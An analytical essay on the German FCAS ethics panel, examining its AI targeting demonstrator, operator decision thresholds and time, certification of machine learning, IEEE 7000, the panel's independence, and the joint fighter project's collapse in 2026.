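In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS* (December 2023), Marischka inferred from the panel's slides and minutes what "responsible human control" would mean in practice. In his account, the software identifies a Russian air-defence vehicle with 83% or 87% certainty, and a person decides whether to attack, ignore or reassess it. He wrote that the rules of engagement could set the certainty required for an attack, that panel members had mentioned 70% or 80% as examples, and that they had called three to five seconds a realistic time for the decision. He found no sign that anyone planned to estimate civilian casualties.

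The 83% and 87% figures are accurate. In the April slides, also titled *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), they appear above buttons marked "Engage", "Ignore" and "Review". By October, "Confirm" and "Reject" had replaced "Engage" and "Ignore" on the panel, a change that separates identifying a vehicle from attacking it. Marischka doesn't mention this change.

His argument about the thresholds is weaker. The figures of 70% and 80% come from a legal comment that rules of engagement will never set a clear percentage, and that the person acting has to be sure and is legally responsible. He did not invent the idea that the rules could set a threshold, though, since the same minutes record the suggestion that they "might decide this". The legal comment isn't reassuring either, because it leaves each operator to decide whether being sure means 70% or 80%.

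The three to five seconds appear in the April minutes as a correction to a scenario that allowed a pilot 30 seconds. According to the next paragraph, the system's design must give the operator more time, for instance through earlier reconnaissance. Marischka leaves this out, but it was only an aim, and the minutes don't show that anyone had achieved it.

Marischka was right about civilian harm. The October screen has fields for the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, but none for people nearby. Koch's 2022 paper treats tolerable collateral harm as part of the human decision. Seven months after Marischka's study, Koch called for functions that quickly calculate each option's probable consequences, with their uncertainties, and present them clearly. Such functions would fill the gap if someone built them, but they could estimate civilian harm only if the civilians had been detected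 first.

Koch's other answer to the shortage of time, in the 2024 essay, is to make the ethical choices in advance, when people set the system's parameters. He accepts that some combat decisions must be automatic, but the operator keeps the power to overrule the system, which Koch calls a "nevertheless". If the operator has only four seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the threshold.

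### Do explanations prevent blind trust?

Koch intends the magnified image and heat map to keep soldiers from confirming a recommendation merely because they trust the system. Experiments outside the military give mixed evidence on whether such explanations work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In maze experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

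Air force officers told the panel that recognising the target in the scenario without AI was hopeless. An operator who can't find an SA-22 unaided may still recognise one in a magnified image, in which case the check is easy and useful. If a tarpaulin covers the vehicle, the image helps little and the operator is left with the machine's percentage. Training may help, and Ethics and Armed Forces quotes Koch as saying that the demonstrator should teach operators what AI can and cannot do, and that an enemy can disrupt it.

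A user trial could measure this by giving operators some wrong recommendations and comparing their mistakes with and without AI, and with and without explanations. Koch's 2022 design included the comparison with and without AI. Panel members wanted to know whether the tool would lower the error rate or create new errors. Osswald and colleagues write that the interface collects users' reactions, but they report no results. The panel's minutes up to March 2023 and Koch's 2024 essay contain no results either. These publications show that engineers can build such a display, but not whether operators make better decisions with it.

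### Certifying what nobody can fully specify

Before an air force can use such a system, an authority has to approve it. Koch's 2022 paper proposed a "box" around the automation, as Rieks later did. It combines coded rules and thresholds with a lock that blocks all automatic use of weapons if anyone tampers with the controls. Simulations, field tests and independent audits would come before deployment. The box can keep a drone out of a city, but it can't protect a construction truck inside the permitted area that the software has rated at 98%.

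In *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, slides for the panel's March 2023 meeting, Koch explained why ordinary certification struggles with AI. Normally a developer specifies what a product should do and shows an authority that it does it. But nobody can fully specify what an SA-22 looks like in every light and under every disguise, and the network that recognises it is largely a black box. He concluded that authorities can certify mainly the development process. He also ruled out "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from sensor input to action, because inspectors must be able to assess each function separately.

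IEEE 7000, a 2021 engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during design, offers one such process. Designers describe how and where people will use the system, and ask those it affects which values are at stake. They use several ethical theories to examine the answers, rank the values and turn them into requirements that engineers can test. For the launcher, "responsibility" might lead to "the officer can judge the evidence", and then to the requirement that "the screen shows the origin of every report". A register lets auditors trace each requirement back to its value.

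The panel's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records doubts that the standard would fully fit FCAS. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) adds that the standard was conceived for non-military uses, but does not give detailed reasons for the doubts. Some are clear from the principles on Koch's slides. The standard calls for open cooperation with everyone affected, including critics, but civilians near a future target cannot join a classified design meeting. Under the standard, organisations should avoid outside services they can't control or access, but FKIE's team had to explain an Airbus model it couldn't inspect. Organisations should also be willing to drop a product on ethical grounds, a decision that for FCAS belonged mostly to governments.

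GhostPlay, a research project on AI for fast military decisions with funding from a Bundeswehr research centre, did use the standard. In *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) report interviews with ten officers about the values such an AI should respect. The sample was not representative, and Hofstetter also runs 21strategies, a company in the project. The officers named so many different values that the authors complained of a lack of precise language for them. One general remarked that some people would call it ethical "when we win and the others lose". Hofstetter and Verbovszky themselves write that future tactical AI "is the commander", which Koch could not accept, since for him only a person can command. A team can therefore follow the standard's steps while holding a view of responsibility opposed to his. In Berlin in November 2026, GhostPlay's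 partners presented AI for naval operations, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026).

By 2026 Koch was putting more weight on data. He told Dickmann that software engineering standards should cover the whole life of the training data, so that developers can trace where it came from, say who is responsible for it and protect it from contamination. Military training data is scarce, and models need continuous retraining to keep their performance from declining. Retraining makes approval harder, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. Koch wants engineers to plan for approval from the start, and said that one major German drone programme failed because its engineers had not. He did not name the programme, but the description fits Euro Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that Germany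 abandoned in 2013 over the cost and difficulty of certifying it.

Tracing data is impossible if a foreign supplier keeps it secret, so for Koch certification is also a question of national control. FKIE contributed to *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Universitäten der Bundeswehr Hamburg und München, 2026), a study the defence ministry requested. Summing up the work for Dickmann, Koch said full AI sovereignty is barely achievable because hardly anyone except the United States and China has the resources. Germany should aim for partial sovereignty in critical areas, where it understands the algorithms, controls the data and can update the systems itself. The Bundeswehr similarly insists on its own operating system for drones, which General Michael Vetter discussed with Locker and Brink in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* (2026). A German-built model can still mistake a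 construction truck for a launcher, but investigators could at least examine the data behind the mistake.

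## What did the FCAS ethics panel do, and what became of it?

To get such principles into a real aircraft, Koch started a panel of experts with Florian Keisinger, a historian who had run Airbus's campaign for FCAS since 2018. According to the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, the panel first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Yvonne Hofstetter, who was later involved in the GhostPlay project, presented the idea there with Koch and Keisinger, but she isn't on the attendance lists of later meetings. The panel launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with an hour-long online discussion.

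Keisinger and Koch wanted the panel to derive ethical guidelines from international law and make sure engineers applied them. It would meet twice a year and publish the results, and its members would be "bound solely by their conscience". The founders called this a first in the history of the Federal Republic. Eighteen members called the undertaking unprecedented worldwide in the FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, a November 2020 newspaper article.

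In the same article they wrote that without a high level of automation, a European system would be "ineffective, and thus pointless". The panel would therefore take automation for granted and discuss how an automated decision could remain a human one. Opponents of FCAS could argue for limits on the programme, but the panel's task assumed that it would go ahead.

The panel's membership was varied for an arms project. It included the novelist Nora Bossong, the Protestant theologians Ellen Ueberschär and Hartwig von Schubert, and Anja Dahlmann, a political scientist who studies the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It also included researchers from think tanks and universities, and officials from the defence and foreign ministries. Bruno Kahl, then president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, is listed for two meetings.

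The FCAS Forum lists 29 participants for March 2023, not counting guests from parliament. Four worked for Airbus, two for FKIE, and seven for the ministries, the air force or the intelligence service, so the builders and their customer made up nearly half of the participants. This had the advantage that the people best placed to change the design heard the arguments themselves. Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, took part in all seven published events, as did whichever general was running the project at the defence ministry.

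### What the meetings produced

| Date | Main business | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Introductions to FCAS, international law and ethics | The panel itself |
| May 2020 | Online discussion | Public launch |
| October 2020 | Threats in 2040, conscience, ethical engineering, how to approach France | Joint newspaper article |
| April 2021 | White paper by Airbus engineers | First sketch of the demonstrator |
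| October 2021 | UN talks, demonstrator scenario | Calls for clearer definitions |
| October 2022 | Turning the law of war into rules for software | Plan for a workshop on applied ethics |
| March 2023 | Future wars, demonstrator, IEEE 7000 | Presentation of a book by panel members and others |

The white paper *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS – An Initial Assessment* was the most systematic attempt to apply existing ethical guidance to the aircraft. A group of Airbus engineers wrote it, having started the work on their own initiative. They used the ALTAI list, an EU expert group's questionnaire on trustworthy AI, which has 131 questions in seven categories, including human oversight, robustness and accountability. They chose several uses of AI in the targeting cycle, which runs from finding and locating a target through classifying and identifying it to attacking it,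 and tried to answer the questions for each use. They hoped the answers would guide critical parts of the design.

At the April 2021 meeting, according to the FCAS Forum, someone objected that the list applied just as well to Facebook or self-driving cars, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. One ALTAI question, for example, is whether a system has a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely. A social network can simply answer yes. For a remote carrier cut off by jamming, engineers first have to decide whether stopping means turning back, circling until the link returns, or finishing an attack that a pilot approved a minute earlier. The questionnaire can start that discussion, but it doesn't help engineers choose between these options.

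Members suggested studying individual uses in detail with pilots and other people affected, and turning the findings into an "ethics roadmap" of design standards for the engineers. Another idea was a list of questions written specifically for FCAS. The FCAS Forum's list of publications includes neither. The demonstrator became the panel's practical project instead.

The panel made slow progress on the underlying questions. The FCAS Forum recorded that in October 2021, two years after the first meeting, members were still asking exactly what the ethical challenge in the demonstrator's scenario was. A year later they discussed whether an AI has to understand a legal rule or only act in line with it. They thought politics and ethics had to define which decisions an AI may make at all. The Forum's minutes for March 2023 contain the same questions in nearly the same words, again without answers.

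At both of these later meetings, participants cited Patriot, an American air-defence system in German service, as proof that automation need not be controversial. They said it had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. This is wrong, because Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon advisory panel later found that operators had been trained to trust the software. According to the FCAS Forum, members had put Patriot's operator interface on their list of things to examine in October 2022. Examining it would have let them study real accidents as well as a simulated one.

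### Independence and influence

Bruno Fichefeux, then head of FCAS at Airbus, called his company the "national prime contractor" in the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*. Airbus stood to gain from public acceptance of FCAS, and it had co-founded the body examining the project's ethics. The manager of its FCAS campaign opened the meetings with Koch, whose own institute worked on the demonstrator under an Airbus contract. This does not make the members insincere, and several had spent years on arms control. Bound only by conscience, they could say what they liked, but nothing in the published aims or minutes allowed them to reject a design, hold up a contract or demand a written reply from Airbus or the ministry.

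The organisers still had good reasons for the format. Fichefeux argued that a project of this size needs people from society with a more critical perspective as early as possible. Changing a requirement on paper is much cheaper than changing an aircraft. The panel also published slides and minutes, including awkward remarks, that an ordinary arms project would have kept secret. Marischka based much of his criticism on them.

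It is harder to tell whether the panel changed any FCAS requirement. At the October 2021 meeting, giving engineers ethical requirements along with the technical ones was still only an ambition, and members learned that the air force chiefs of the three countries had already approved the first common operational requirements. No published document links a requirement, in that set or a later one, to the panel's advice. Some influence is possible, because many requirements are classified and Grohs or the generals may have taken ideas back to their work. An IEEE 7000 value register would have shown any such link, but the panel published none.

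### France, Spain and the missing subjects

FCAS was shared by Germany, France and Spain, and the panel knew that a limit only Germans had agreed on could not bind the common aircraft. The FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020) records that engineers had no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain, and that everyone who spoke on the matter wanted to include both. John Reyels of the German foreign ministry advised offering guidelines to the French, who might resist legally binding rules. One participant warned that France would feel excluded if the invitation came too late.

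A Spanish colonel attended in October 2021, and the minutes describe Spain as very interested in the ethics of target recognition. The attendance lists for the next two meetings include nobody from Spain. No French official appears on any of the lists, and members heard that France had "its own procedures and formats".

Marischka doubted that an invitation would have helped. He asked why France and Spain should commit themselves to a design that would predictably lose to rival systems and sell badly. Reyels had expected that building legal compliance into the aircraft could instead improve its export chances. Neither had evidence about buyers. In principle, France's position was close to Germany's. In April 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that June the two governments jointly proposed in Geneva that states renounce weapons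 operating completely outside a human chain of command. But that wording, like Germany's own policy, allowed FCAS, so France's support for it doesn't show whether the French air force would have accepted software that makes a pilot stop and check.

Marischka also criticised the panel for largely ignoring electronic warfare, where AI systems increasingly hide their own side's signals and deceive enemy sensors autonomously. He considered this a serious gap because France wanted the crewed fighter to carry nuclear weapons. One possible danger, which he did not spell out, is that an air-defence commander who sees false or missing aircraft on the radar, and knows that some of the real ones can carry nuclear bombs, may mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one. The safeguards in the demonstrator would not apply, because no operator confirms a target at any point in this scenario.

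The minutes mostly support Marischka. Koch told the 2020 meeting that dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum was crucial for FCAS, and members later discussed using intercepted signals, but electronic warfare was never a separate agenda item. French nuclear weapons came up in 2020 as a difference between the two countries' political cultures, but the minutes contain no discussion of a nuclear mission for the aircraft. Marischka's further charge, that the panel probably did a disservice to efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, is more speculative, since he names no negotiation it affected.

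### The end of the joint fighter

The panel's last published minutes are from its meeting on 31 March 2023. In May 2026 they were still the newest item on its front page, the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. At two meetings a year, the panel should have met about six more times by then. It did not announce that it had closed, so it may have kept meeting privately, but if so, it had given up the transparency that was one of its main achievements.

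The fighter project continued for three years after the panel's last published meeting. In early June 2026, on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron concluded that they could not break months of deadlock over the aircraft. Rinke (2026), citing two German officials, reported the decision on 8 June in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and the French manufacturer Dassault had fought over technical specifications and control of the project. A German official quoted in AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* said the two leaders had accepted that the companies would not agree on a joint aircraft.

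The governments also wanted different aircraft. Merz had said in February that France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from an aircraft carrier, and that the German military currently did not, according to Space War's *Military Space News* (2026). He had also questioned whether a crewed fighter of this generation still made sense for Germany.

None of these accounts mentions ethics, limits on AI or human control as a reason for the break-up. The partners split over who would build the aircraft and what it should carry, so Marischka's prediction that France would refuse the panel's limits was never tested. He was right that FCAS was unlikely to be completed as planned. The nuclear role, which the panel had left aside, was one of the issues that divided the two countries.

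### What is left of the combat cloud

The German official told AFP that the "actual core of FCAS", the combat cloud, would continue as a European system. Rinke's sources said that keeping the FCAS name for the cloud was a way to save face, and Rinke called the compromise mainly symbolic. Shortly before a Franco-German meeting in July, fourteen researchers from the two countries appealed to their governments to save the cloud. In *Combat Cloud*, Dumont (2026) suspected that the outcome was already settled.

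At that meeting Merz blamed the fighter's failure on industrial disagreements and said work on the combat cloud would continue, according to Xinhua's *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation* (2026). The official conclusions, published by the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026), contain a more modest commitment to define a Franco-German "European collaborative combat standard" so that fighters and drones from different countries can work together. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes the plan as a standard for the combat cloud with an open, modular architecture.

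A common standard requires less of the countries than a common network would. Each can build its own cloud and decide what its drones may do without asking permission, as long as its messages follow the standard. The message format still matters for Koch's programme, because German software can discard duplicated reports only if French drones tag theirs with their origin. Engineers would have to write that tag into the standard now, and the ethics panel would have been an obvious place to ask for it.

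Germany is meanwhile building its own software. Helsing, a Munich defence-AI company, belonged to a consortium that received the first orders for an AI "backbone" for FCAS in 2023. In June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for the company, according to *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026). Helsing is to write combat-cloud software, salvaged from FCAS, for CFSN, a national project for uncrewed combat aircraft. *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (Großwald, 2026) reports that by November the company had given the Bundeswehr's procurement office the source code for the first version of the mission software, and that the state owns this code. Inspectors who have the code can check how the software combines reports, which FKIE's team could not do with Airbus's recognition software. To check any neural network in the system, they would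 also need the training data.

The crewed fighter still has no successor project. The existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026, and German and Spanish companies have asked for money to continue their work (Sprenger, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, 2026). In mid-November, the search for partners was unresolved and had drawn criticism from Italy (Linnemann, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, 2026). By the end of the month, the German government was considering whether to join GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, or develop an aircraft with Sweden and Spain (hartpunkt, *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung*, 2026). GCAP has been running for several years, so many of its requirements are probably already fixed. A new project with Sweden and Spain would leave more time to put ethical requirements into the first specification.
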